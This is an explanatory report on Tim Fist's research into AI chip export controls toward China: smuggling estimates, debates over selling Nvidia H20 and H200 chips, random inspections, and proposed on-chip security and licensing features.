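# Tim Fist's Work on AI Chip Policy at CNAS and the Institute for Progress

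## Tim Fist's career and the export rules behind his work

Tim Fist is an Australian engineer and policy researcher who writes about compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. He directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., and holds an adjunct post at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the national security think tank where he worked before. His best-known papers are about how AI chips reach China despite American export controls, and about security features that chipmakers could add to make those controls easier to enforce. Since 2024 he has also written about where the United States will find the sites and electricity for AI data centers. He wrote nearly all of these papers with co-authors.

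### Career

Fist studied aerospace engineering and political science at Monash University in Australia, then worked for four years as a machine learning engineer. He was a senior engineer and later head of product at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy, and then head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. Some of the software he wrote in these years runs on a satellite in orbit, according to *Tim Fist*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank.

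SEMI's *Tim F*, a 2023 profile from the chip industry's trade association, lists Fist as a fellow in CNAS's technology and national security program. He had moved to IFP by June 6, 2024. CNAS's *Tim Fist*, a speaker page for a conference that day, lists him as "Senior Tech Fellow, Institute for Progress", with an adjunct post at CNAS. IFP has since made him director of emerging technology policy. He still held that job in August 2026, when Institute for Progress' *Emerging Technology* listed him among its research staff. He is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford and a research affiliate of the university's AI Governance Initiative. According to ITIF, his doctoral research is on the security of AI chips.

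CNAS and the Institute for Progress differ in scope and funding. CNAS covers defense and foreign policy broadly. It takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and publishes a list of its donors. In June 2024 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave CNAS two years of funding for work related to Fist's field, on competition between the United States and China in emerging technologies (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Center for a New American Security*, 2024).

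The Institute for Progress (IFP) is younger than CNAS and works on innovation policy, including research funding, high-skilled immigration, infrastructure and AI. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched it in 2022, and by May 2026 it had 35 staff. IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters and accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments, so no chipmaker or AI company directly pays for Fist's papers there. Open Philanthropy is a major funder, though. It recommended three grants to IFP worth $9,341,660 over three years, according to its *Institute for Progress General Support 2023*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and in July 2026 it hired Watney, who had managed IFP's AI work. He oversees its work on American AI policy, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director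 of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

### From restricting chips to building data centers

At CNAS, Fist worked on restricting access to AI chips. In 2023, he and Erich Grunewald estimated how many AI chips were being smuggled into China, and they returned to the question in 2025. He also wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers, which is about security features in the hardware.

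At IFP, Fist also took up data center policy. Four days after the CNAS conference, IFP announced a series of papers, Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), which aimed to get AI data centers built in the United States, power them with new energy technologies, and protect the models inside them from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how such a data center works, and Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two. By March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) had turned the idea into a formal proposal in its submission to the White House's AI Action Plan. It asked for Special Compute Zones, where the government would speed up the building of large AI data centers in return for stronger security.

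Fist kept writing about chips throughout this period. His publication page, Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist*, lists an April 2025 paper on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and papers from October and December 2025 on whether to let China buy more powerful chips. In April 2025 he also testified to the House science committee on what the United States should learn from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had startled Washington that winter. Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026) describes another of his projects, the Launch Sequence, through which IFP solicits short pitches for work that would prepare the world for advanced AI, helps develop them and finds funders. IFP pays $10,000 for each published proposal.

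Restricting Chinese access and building at home can look like separate causes. In Fist's work they act on the same quantity, the ratio of American to Chinese compute: export controls hold down the Chinese side of it and new data centers raise the American side. His most recent signed report sets the two out together. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, put the current ratio at about ten to one and credit it with an American lead of about eight months in what AI models can do. (The full list of authors is Fist, Saif Khan, Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman.)

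In that report, from August 2026, Fist and colleagues also argue that a longer lead would let American companies move chips from the riskiest research to safety work without falling behind China, a purpose the earlier papers stressed less. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to "pace" AI development, because they expected AI systems to take over AI research. Fist and colleagues find fairly good evidence that this automation will be fast, though they consider the evidence about its dangers thin. They still recommend 23 preparatory measures, chosen to have few downsides if the danger never comes. Several of the measures would use chips to let two rival governments check what each other's data centers were doing.

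### Why AI depends on chips

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, a computer runs text through the weights, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. An AI chip, also called a GPU or accelerator, is a data center processor that does thousands of these multiplications at once.

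Such a chip's usefulness depends on the speed of its arithmetic, its memory, and its links to other chips. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so the speed of the links matters a great deal. During inference, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory as it produces an answer, and memory speed is often the limit. Chip designers can raise or lower these three speeds separately, which explains much of what happened to the export rules.

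When it announced its 2024 series, the Institute for Progress noted that the best language models of that year had the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT-1 from 2018, and that the main difference was a millionfold increase in the computation used to train them. By then, a single AI data center held tens of thousands of chips and could draw as much power as a city of 100,000 people. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI calculates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

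Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy algorithms and training data, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. Fist's field is based on this reasoning, which the August 2026 Institute for Progress report restates. The report also contains the main reason to be modest about it, which is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year. If so, withholding chips delays a rival from reaching that ability but cannot prevent it.

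Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia, which names its chip generations after scientists. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation. Hopper followed in 2022 and includes the H100, H200 and H20. Blackwell came next, with the B200, the B300 and the B30A, a less powerful version that Nvidia planned for China.

### The export rules of 2022 and 2023

Export controls require a seller to get a license before sending certain goods to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China, along with controls on the machines that make advanced chips. The rule covered chips made abroad with American technology, which was essential because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

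Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if it met thresholds for both processing power and data transfer. To measure processing power, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could do each second by the number of bits in each operation, and it set the threshold at 4,800. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The data transfer threshold was met if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

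A chip needed a license only if it exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia lowered just one, the speed of the link between chips. It released the A800, an A100 with the same computing performance but a link of 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similarly modified H100. Slower links make large training runs harder, but good engineers can work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

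BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link test, so an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. To keep companies from dividing one strong chip into several weaker ones, it added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Data center chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 now needed a license too. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a range below these limits. BIS also extended the license requirement to about forty more countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to go through intermediaries.

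Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where the notification band began for chips of its density.

| Chip | Generation | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | Ampere | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
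| H800 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | Hopper | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20's arithmetic score is about 15 percent of the H100's, so it is a poor chip for training. But neither rule limited the speed of a chip's memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. This made the H20 an excellent chip for much inference work, and China could buy it freely until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need an export license.

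RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) harshly criticizes this record, saying that officials took months to act despite warnings while chips well suited to running models kept flowing to China. RAND still defends the controls, arguing that they have raised China's costs and substantially slowed its progress. It adds that controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run, which would explain how a company like DeepSeek could still produce a competitive model. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come with unlimited chips.

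### Three disputes

The rules left a good deal unsettled, and most of Fist's work since 2023 bears on one of three disputes.

Chips reach China through smuggling and through sales that Washington permits, and Chinese companies also rent them in other countries. How much compute China gets in these ways is uncertain, and so is how much it matters. Fist and colleagues estimate that tighter controls could raise the American advantage in compute from ten to one to well over a hundred to one, but that this would add only several months to the American lead in AI models. Nvidia has long maintained that refusing to sell to China mostly helps Chinese chipmakers.

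Another dispute is over enforcement. A license requirement does little if chips shipped to Malaysia can be diverted to Shenzhen, and BIS is a small agency. Fist and his co-authors want more inspections, checks on chips' locations, and perhaps hardware that can prove how it is being used or limit that use. Each of these measures costs money or reduces trust, and attackers may be able to exploit a feature that lets an authority restrict a chip remotely.

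Fist and Datta set a target of building 5-gigawatt computing clusters in the United States within five years. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. In 2024 they saw new power supply as the main obstacle, but local opposition has since become another. By August 2026 fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centers, according to the Institute for Progress, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones.

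## How many AI chips reach China, by smuggling and by permitted sale

Fist has tried to estimate how many AI chips reach China through smuggling and through sales that Washington permits. His smuggling estimates are less reliable because there are no public records of smuggling, but his later work on permitted sales also uses them.

### Two estimates of smuggling

In October 2023, Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) focused more on the years ahead. If people linked to China set out to smuggle on a large scale, Fist and Grunewald expected them to obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and they asked readers to treat the numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling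 was plausible. They thought that ideally no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year would get through, because a lab needs thousands or tens of thousands to train a leading model.

They published a much higher estimate in June 2025, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the inference compute (range 1 to 30 percent). The rest came from Huawei's Ascend chips and from H20s that Nvidia sold legally.

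Fist and Grunewald used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times, draws a new value for each unknown input on every run, and collects the spread of results. They modeled the two smuggling routes they thought most likely. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, order large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send part of each order to China. The inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, come from real cases where possible.

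Most of those cases come from the press. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and another worth $103 million. As a rough check, Fist and Grunewald searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. That implied around 100,000 H100s in total, close to the median, though Fist and Grunewald call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Resellers may exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice, and the stock on sale in December 2024 is not the same as the number of chips that arrived during the year.

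The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. The total would be far larger if reporters found one in fifty of the large operations than if they found half. The simulation also multiplies several such unknowns, so the errors compound. BIS could narrow the range, but it has no reliable record of where chips go after export.

The two papers also conflict somewhat. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a later paper by Fist and colleagues, puts the 140,000 chips at about 4 percent of the computing power of all American AI chips made in 2024. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald had given roughly that share of world production as the best result smugglers could hope for in 2025. Either smugglers did far better than Fist and Grunewald expected, or the median estimate is too high.

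### What the prosecutions add

Criminal cases make the bottom of the range, 10,000 chips, look too low. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which the press linked to Nvidia chips. The $120 million order works out at $50,000 per H100, including the server. At that price, the Singapore servers would hold about 7,800 chips. If the reports are right and all the chips reached China, the three cases together would account for about 12,000.

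The largest American case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The same arithmetic gives about 50,000 chips, although newer chips cost more and prosecutors do not allege that every server went to China. The scheme resembles the second route in the simulation, in which a front company buys in bulk from a server builder. Together the cases make a total in the tens of thousands plausible, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is closer to 60,000 or 300,000.

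Nvidia has also changed its public position. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). When senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, he said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips; the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang did not estimate how many chips are smuggled.

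### The H20 and the supercomputer rule

In April 2025, IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that the largest pending order of H20s was probably illegal, even though Nvidia did not need a license to sell the chip to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, and China already had about a million. IFP's strategic concern was that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, which developers had begun to use heavily while building models, for instance to generate training data.

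The legal argument relied on a separate rule, which forbids the export of such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", meaning a machine above a set level of performance. Fist and his co-authors calculated that a site would reach that level with about 2,700 H20s. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to split their order among some 500 sites, each below that size. They thought this very unlikely, because AI data centers gain so much from scale. They also pointed to Tencent, which appeared to have trained a large model on H20s, and calculated that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to be legal.

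This evidence was circumstantial, and the authors accepted that the buyers could in theory have complied. Companies that only run finished models can also spread their chips over many sites more easily than companies that train them. Still, 500 sites is a lot for three companies, and the government reached a similar view. Shortly after the paper came out, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it that the supercomputer restriction covered H20 exports. The timing suggests that the officials had decided before they could read the paper.

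Later in 2025 the US government reversed this policy, announcing that it would license H20 sales, and approved limited quantities. Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Debate in Washington moved on to more powerful chips.

### Modeling the sale of stronger chips

Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, which has half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. The October 2025 paper on Blackwell chips explains that halving a chip's performance does little to limit Chinese labs, because buyers link chips into clusters. A Chinese lab could match an American cluster of B300s by buying twice as many B30As, for about 20 percent more money.

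The paper then estimates how much new AI compute each country would get in 2026. It measures compute in B300 equivalents, the number of B300s with the same processing performance. American companies would make 6.89 million, and three quarters of those not sold to China would stay in the United States. China would make 167,000. The authors vary how much China buys or smuggles, and whether chipmakers could expand production to meet the extra demand.

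| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| No sales, smugglers take 4% of US output | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

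The 4 percent figure for smuggling is based on the median estimate of 140,000 chips, so it shares that estimate's uncertainty. If 10,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, the same calculation gives an American advantage of about 28 to 1 instead of 11.7 to 1, and if 300,000 were smuggled, about 7 to 1. In this model, weak enforcement could eliminate most of the American advantage before any legal sales. The sales scenarios rest on looser guesses. The 26 percent was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45 percent comes from China's stockpiling of chipmaking machines in 2024.

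President Trump declined to release the B30A in November 2025, and attention turned to the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation. Saif Khan, Tao Burga, Fist and Georgia Adamson applied nearly the same model to it in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). They found that Chinese labs could use H200s to match American training clusters at about 50 percent higher cost. Huawei planned no comparable chip before late 2027.

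The results depend on the numerical precision companies use. Blackwell chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 would be 21 to 1 if everyone used 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to 1 if American companies made full use of 4-bit. Unlimited sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, would cut that ratio to between 1.3 and 4.0 in the 8-bit case and between 2.1 and 6.7 in the 4-bit case, depending on how much China bought.

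The paper's summary gives the combined range as 6.7 to 1.2, but the body has 1.3 instead of 1.2. One sentence in the body also attributes the 8-bit results to the 4-bit case, apparently because a "not" is missing. Neither slip changes the argument. The volume of sales matters much more, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that month, because a few hundred thousand H200s would do far less than several million.

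### Whether sales to China displace American orders

The day after the date on the H200 paper, Trump announced that he would allow the sales. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it reviews each application. The rule caps total shipments of a chip at half the number American buyers have bought for domestic use, according to CNAS (2026). The government also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Exporters must certify that their sales will not reduce supply for American customers.

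BIS gave no method for judging that last condition, so Fist and colleagues proposed one in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). They estimated that the cap could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. They then separated chips that Nvidia had already made from those it would have to make.

They found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock to China would harm American buyers. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s on hand in late 2025, and its worldwide Hopper sales had fallen from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American companies wanted newer chips. Some might have bought H200s at the $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, but only private price data could show whether they would have.

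Making new H200s, however, requires manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that newer chips also need, and suppliers had sold out of all three. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory and a B200 uses eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could instead supply 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 units of processing performance for every unit China gained. That figure assumes that memory makers cannot raise output at all, which is an extreme case but not far from conditions in early 2026. That March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its next generation of chips for American customers, which is some evidence that the two compete for supply.

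### The case for selling

Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving it up would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which ties China's AI industry to an American supplier. Sales also pay for research at Nvidia, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market and the revenue and bug reports it needs to compete worldwide. While advising Trump on AI, David Sacks similarly defended selling older chips as a way to take business from Huawei without giving China the best hardware.

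The research argument depends on which chips Nvidia sells. In 2025 Nvidia could sell all the newest chips it made, so one more customer for them would have added little. But it struggled to sell its old H200s outside China. At $27,000 each, the 700,000 in stock would bring in about $19 billion, and Fist and his colleagues had themselves found little evidence that Americans wanted them.

The rest of the disagreement is over whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. An Nvidia sale adds little to China's total compute if it takes a customer from a Huawei with spare chips to sell, but it adds the chip's full compute if Huawei sells out regardless. Fist and colleagues think Huawei will sell out regardless. They collected analysts' forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026, which ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. The Council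 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly projects that Huawei's computing output will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

Fist and colleagues add that Beijing will guarantee buyers for Huawei whatever Washington does, so chip sales to China would not deprive Huawei of customers. This is harder to establish than the production gap, because their model covers a single year and the sellers worry about what Huawei might become after a decade without foreign competition at home. Huawei's output could also grow faster than forecast if chipmaking machines get past export controls, which Fist and colleagues want to tighten.

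### What happened when Washington allowed sales

Washington licensed H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The next month, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China was issuing import licenses case by case. American licenses seem to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

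On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to October 25 and that Kress did not explain why it stopped. About 600,000 more H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

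At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000 H200s. That is less than a tenth of what the BIS rule could have allowed, and fewer than the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in during 2024. Fist and his colleagues wrongly expected Chinese import limits to be brief or narrow, because local chipmakers could not meet demand, as they wrote in their October 2025 paper. In December they expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers. In 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the chips more tightly than Washington restricted their export, but unlimited sales would still have the effects Fist and his colleagues calculated if Beijing allowed the imports.

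The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added to China's chip supply rather than replaced Huawei's chips, at least in the short run. By the conversion in the Blackwell paper, they equal about 159,000 B300s, as much as the highest forecast of Huawei's output for the whole year, so Huawei could not have filled the gap. Beijing accepted the shortage, apparently to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology. This weakens the claim that a willingness to sell keeps China dependent, since the Chinese government can refuse to buy. It also suggests that Chinese officials agree with Nvidia that American chips would hurt Huawei if they came in freely.

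Huawei may be even further behind than forecasts of its output suggest. IFP pointed out in the Blackwell paper that analysts base these forecasts mostly on estimates of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart by then contained processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled both before Washington tightened its rules, so China may not yet have been making such chips in volume in 2025.

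The sellers' warning looks strongest on software. In IFP's H200 paper, Fist and colleagues accept that a complete ban could lead Beijing to send Huawei's chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve the software that runs on them. Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. But Fist and colleagues expect leading Chinese developers to support Huawei's software in any case, willingly or not, and they argue that better software won't help Huawei much while it cannot make more chips. If they are right, Nvidia's hold on those developers will weaken whether or not Washington allows sales.

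Washington issued new export rules on November 16, the day before Nvidia announced its halt. *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes a widening gap between a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress that is likely to tighten chip controls.

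## Finding smuggled chips: inspections, location checks and on-chip licenses

A limit on chip sales to China works only if officials can tell when chips sold elsewhere end up there. Since BIS lacked a reliable record of exported chips, Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 that the agency start one and check it by inspecting chips at random.

### A registry and random inspections

Under the plan in their 2023 CNAS paper, a registry would list the owner of every exported AI chip, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to produce them at short notice. To save money, an owner could mail the chip to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world, where staff would check its ID and look for tampering. The deadline would leave too little time to bring a smuggled chip back from China. If an owner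 failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate or temporarily block further purchases.

The inspectors would not have to find every smuggled chip, only to notice when thousands were missing. Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are in China. One random draw misses the smuggled chips with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. If BIS wants a probability p of hitting at least one, it needs

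n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald put the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million and the number smuggled at 10,000, roughly a large training cluster. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip, BIS would need ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229, inspections. It would repeat this every six months, for about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grew to 10 million with the same 10,000 smuggled, BIS would need about 2,300 inspections per half year, or 4,600 a year. Fist and Grunewald round the yearly totals to 500 and 5,000.

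Ten times as many inspections would cost only 8 percent more, $11.8 million a year instead of $10.9 million, because $9.9 million would pay for 33 employees and each inspection adds about $200. The inspections wouldn't disrupt data centers much either. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 percent of these chips fail each year and need replacing anyway, while BIS would inspect one in 2,000.

The calculation holds only if the registry is accurate and chips are selected at random. A front company could report that it had destroyed chips it had sent to China, and chips that smugglers bought inside the United States would never enter a registry of exports. A missing chip also proves little by itself, because honest owners lose chips too. If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, a random sample of 229 would include only two or three of them, so BIS would still have to investigate.

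Smuggling on the scale that Fist and Grunewald later estimated for 2024 would be easier to catch. If 140,000 of 10 million registered chips were missing, even a random sample of 229 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### Money, tips and export notices

BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering every kind of controlled good. In 2023 Fist and Grunewald asked Congress for an extra $57 million a year for the bureau, about $45 million to modernize enforcement and the rest for the chip inspections. In their June 2025 CNAS paper they supported a larger White House request, which would raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. They estimated that smugglers had profited by about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement.

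They also proposed paying whistleblowers who report export violations. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their tips lead to and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Fist and Grunewald also wanted to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. Insiders at a server maker or freight company may know things that an inspector would find only by luck. Fist and Grunewald expect the program to pay for itself, but it would do so only if violators had assets within reach of American courts, and many front companies probably don't.

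Instead of the full registry, the 2025 paper recommended that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS went further for some countries in November 2026, when it began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). BIS can learn from a license application who is buying the chips and where they are going, but it can't detect a later resale from the application alone. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, but it isn't among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in this year's defense bill.

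### Building enforcement into the chip

Inspectors can only visit sites they are allowed to enter. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed on-chip governance mechanisms, which are security features in a chip or its attached hardware that can prove how the chip is used or limit that use.

Their design puts a security module, a hardened component, on every high-performance data center chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module also checks for an operating license, a digital key specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from working. If BIS discovered that a cloud company in Malaysia had sent a batch of chips to China, for example, the issuer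 could refuse to renew the chips' licenses, and they would stop working once their current licenses expired.

The module would also support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself and the software it is running. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm that the statement came from that chip. The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outside software cannot read or alter, to support claims about what the chip is computing. A company could use these tools to prove how much computation went into a training run without revealing its model or data. Two governments could use the same kind of proof to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

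Many of the necessary parts already exist. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But companies mostly designed these features to stop attacks made through software or by people with little time and money, whereas a smuggler has the chip in hand and can work on it for months.

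Aarne, Fist and Withers consider three kinds of users who might try to get around the mechanism. Minimally adversarial users have little reason to cheat, so modest protection may be enough. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to get caught. Tamper-evident chips, which show lasting signs of interference, can work well against this user if inspectors visit occasionally. An open adversary doesn't care about getting caught, so the chip itself has to withstand physical attack. A cloud company in Southeast Asia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia is probably a covert adversary at worst. The owner of a chip already smuggled into China has much less to lose from getting caught.

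Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest introducing the features in stages. Chipmakers would start with a firmware update that adds a simple operating license to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. They would make the next chips tamper-evident, and later ones as close to tamper-proof as possible. The paper estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years of serious work to achieve adequate hardware security. If they had begun when it came out, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028.

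### Market access as the reward

Chipmakers have little reason to pay for features that restrict their own products, so Fist and his co-authors propose conditional export controls. The Commerce Department would promise easier access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. It could agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its policy of refusing licenses for lower-risk customers in China. It could also replace a ban on a whole country with rules aimed at particular users. The reward would require no public money, because it would come from sales that chipmakers otherwise could not make.

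This gives the proposal an appeal to industry that inspections lack. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that broad controls hurt American companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without them, and that better enforcement would allow narrower controls. But the bargain requires trust on both sides. Nvidia would spend years on a feature in return for a promise about export policy, and the US government reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025 alone. The government would have to rely on the feature after the chips were exported. If someone broke it, officials could tighten the rules for future shipments but couldn't recall chips already shipped.

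The Trump administration allowed H200 sales in January 2026 in return for a tariff and promises from exporters, which left it with less to offer as a reward for better security.

### From operating licenses to location checks

By 2025 Fist had narrowed his request to chipmakers. He and Grunewald asked them to add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. BIS could use its existing powers to require this proof periodically as a condition of an export license.

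In Congress, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, also told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce in May 2025, kept the tracking from that plan. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a study.

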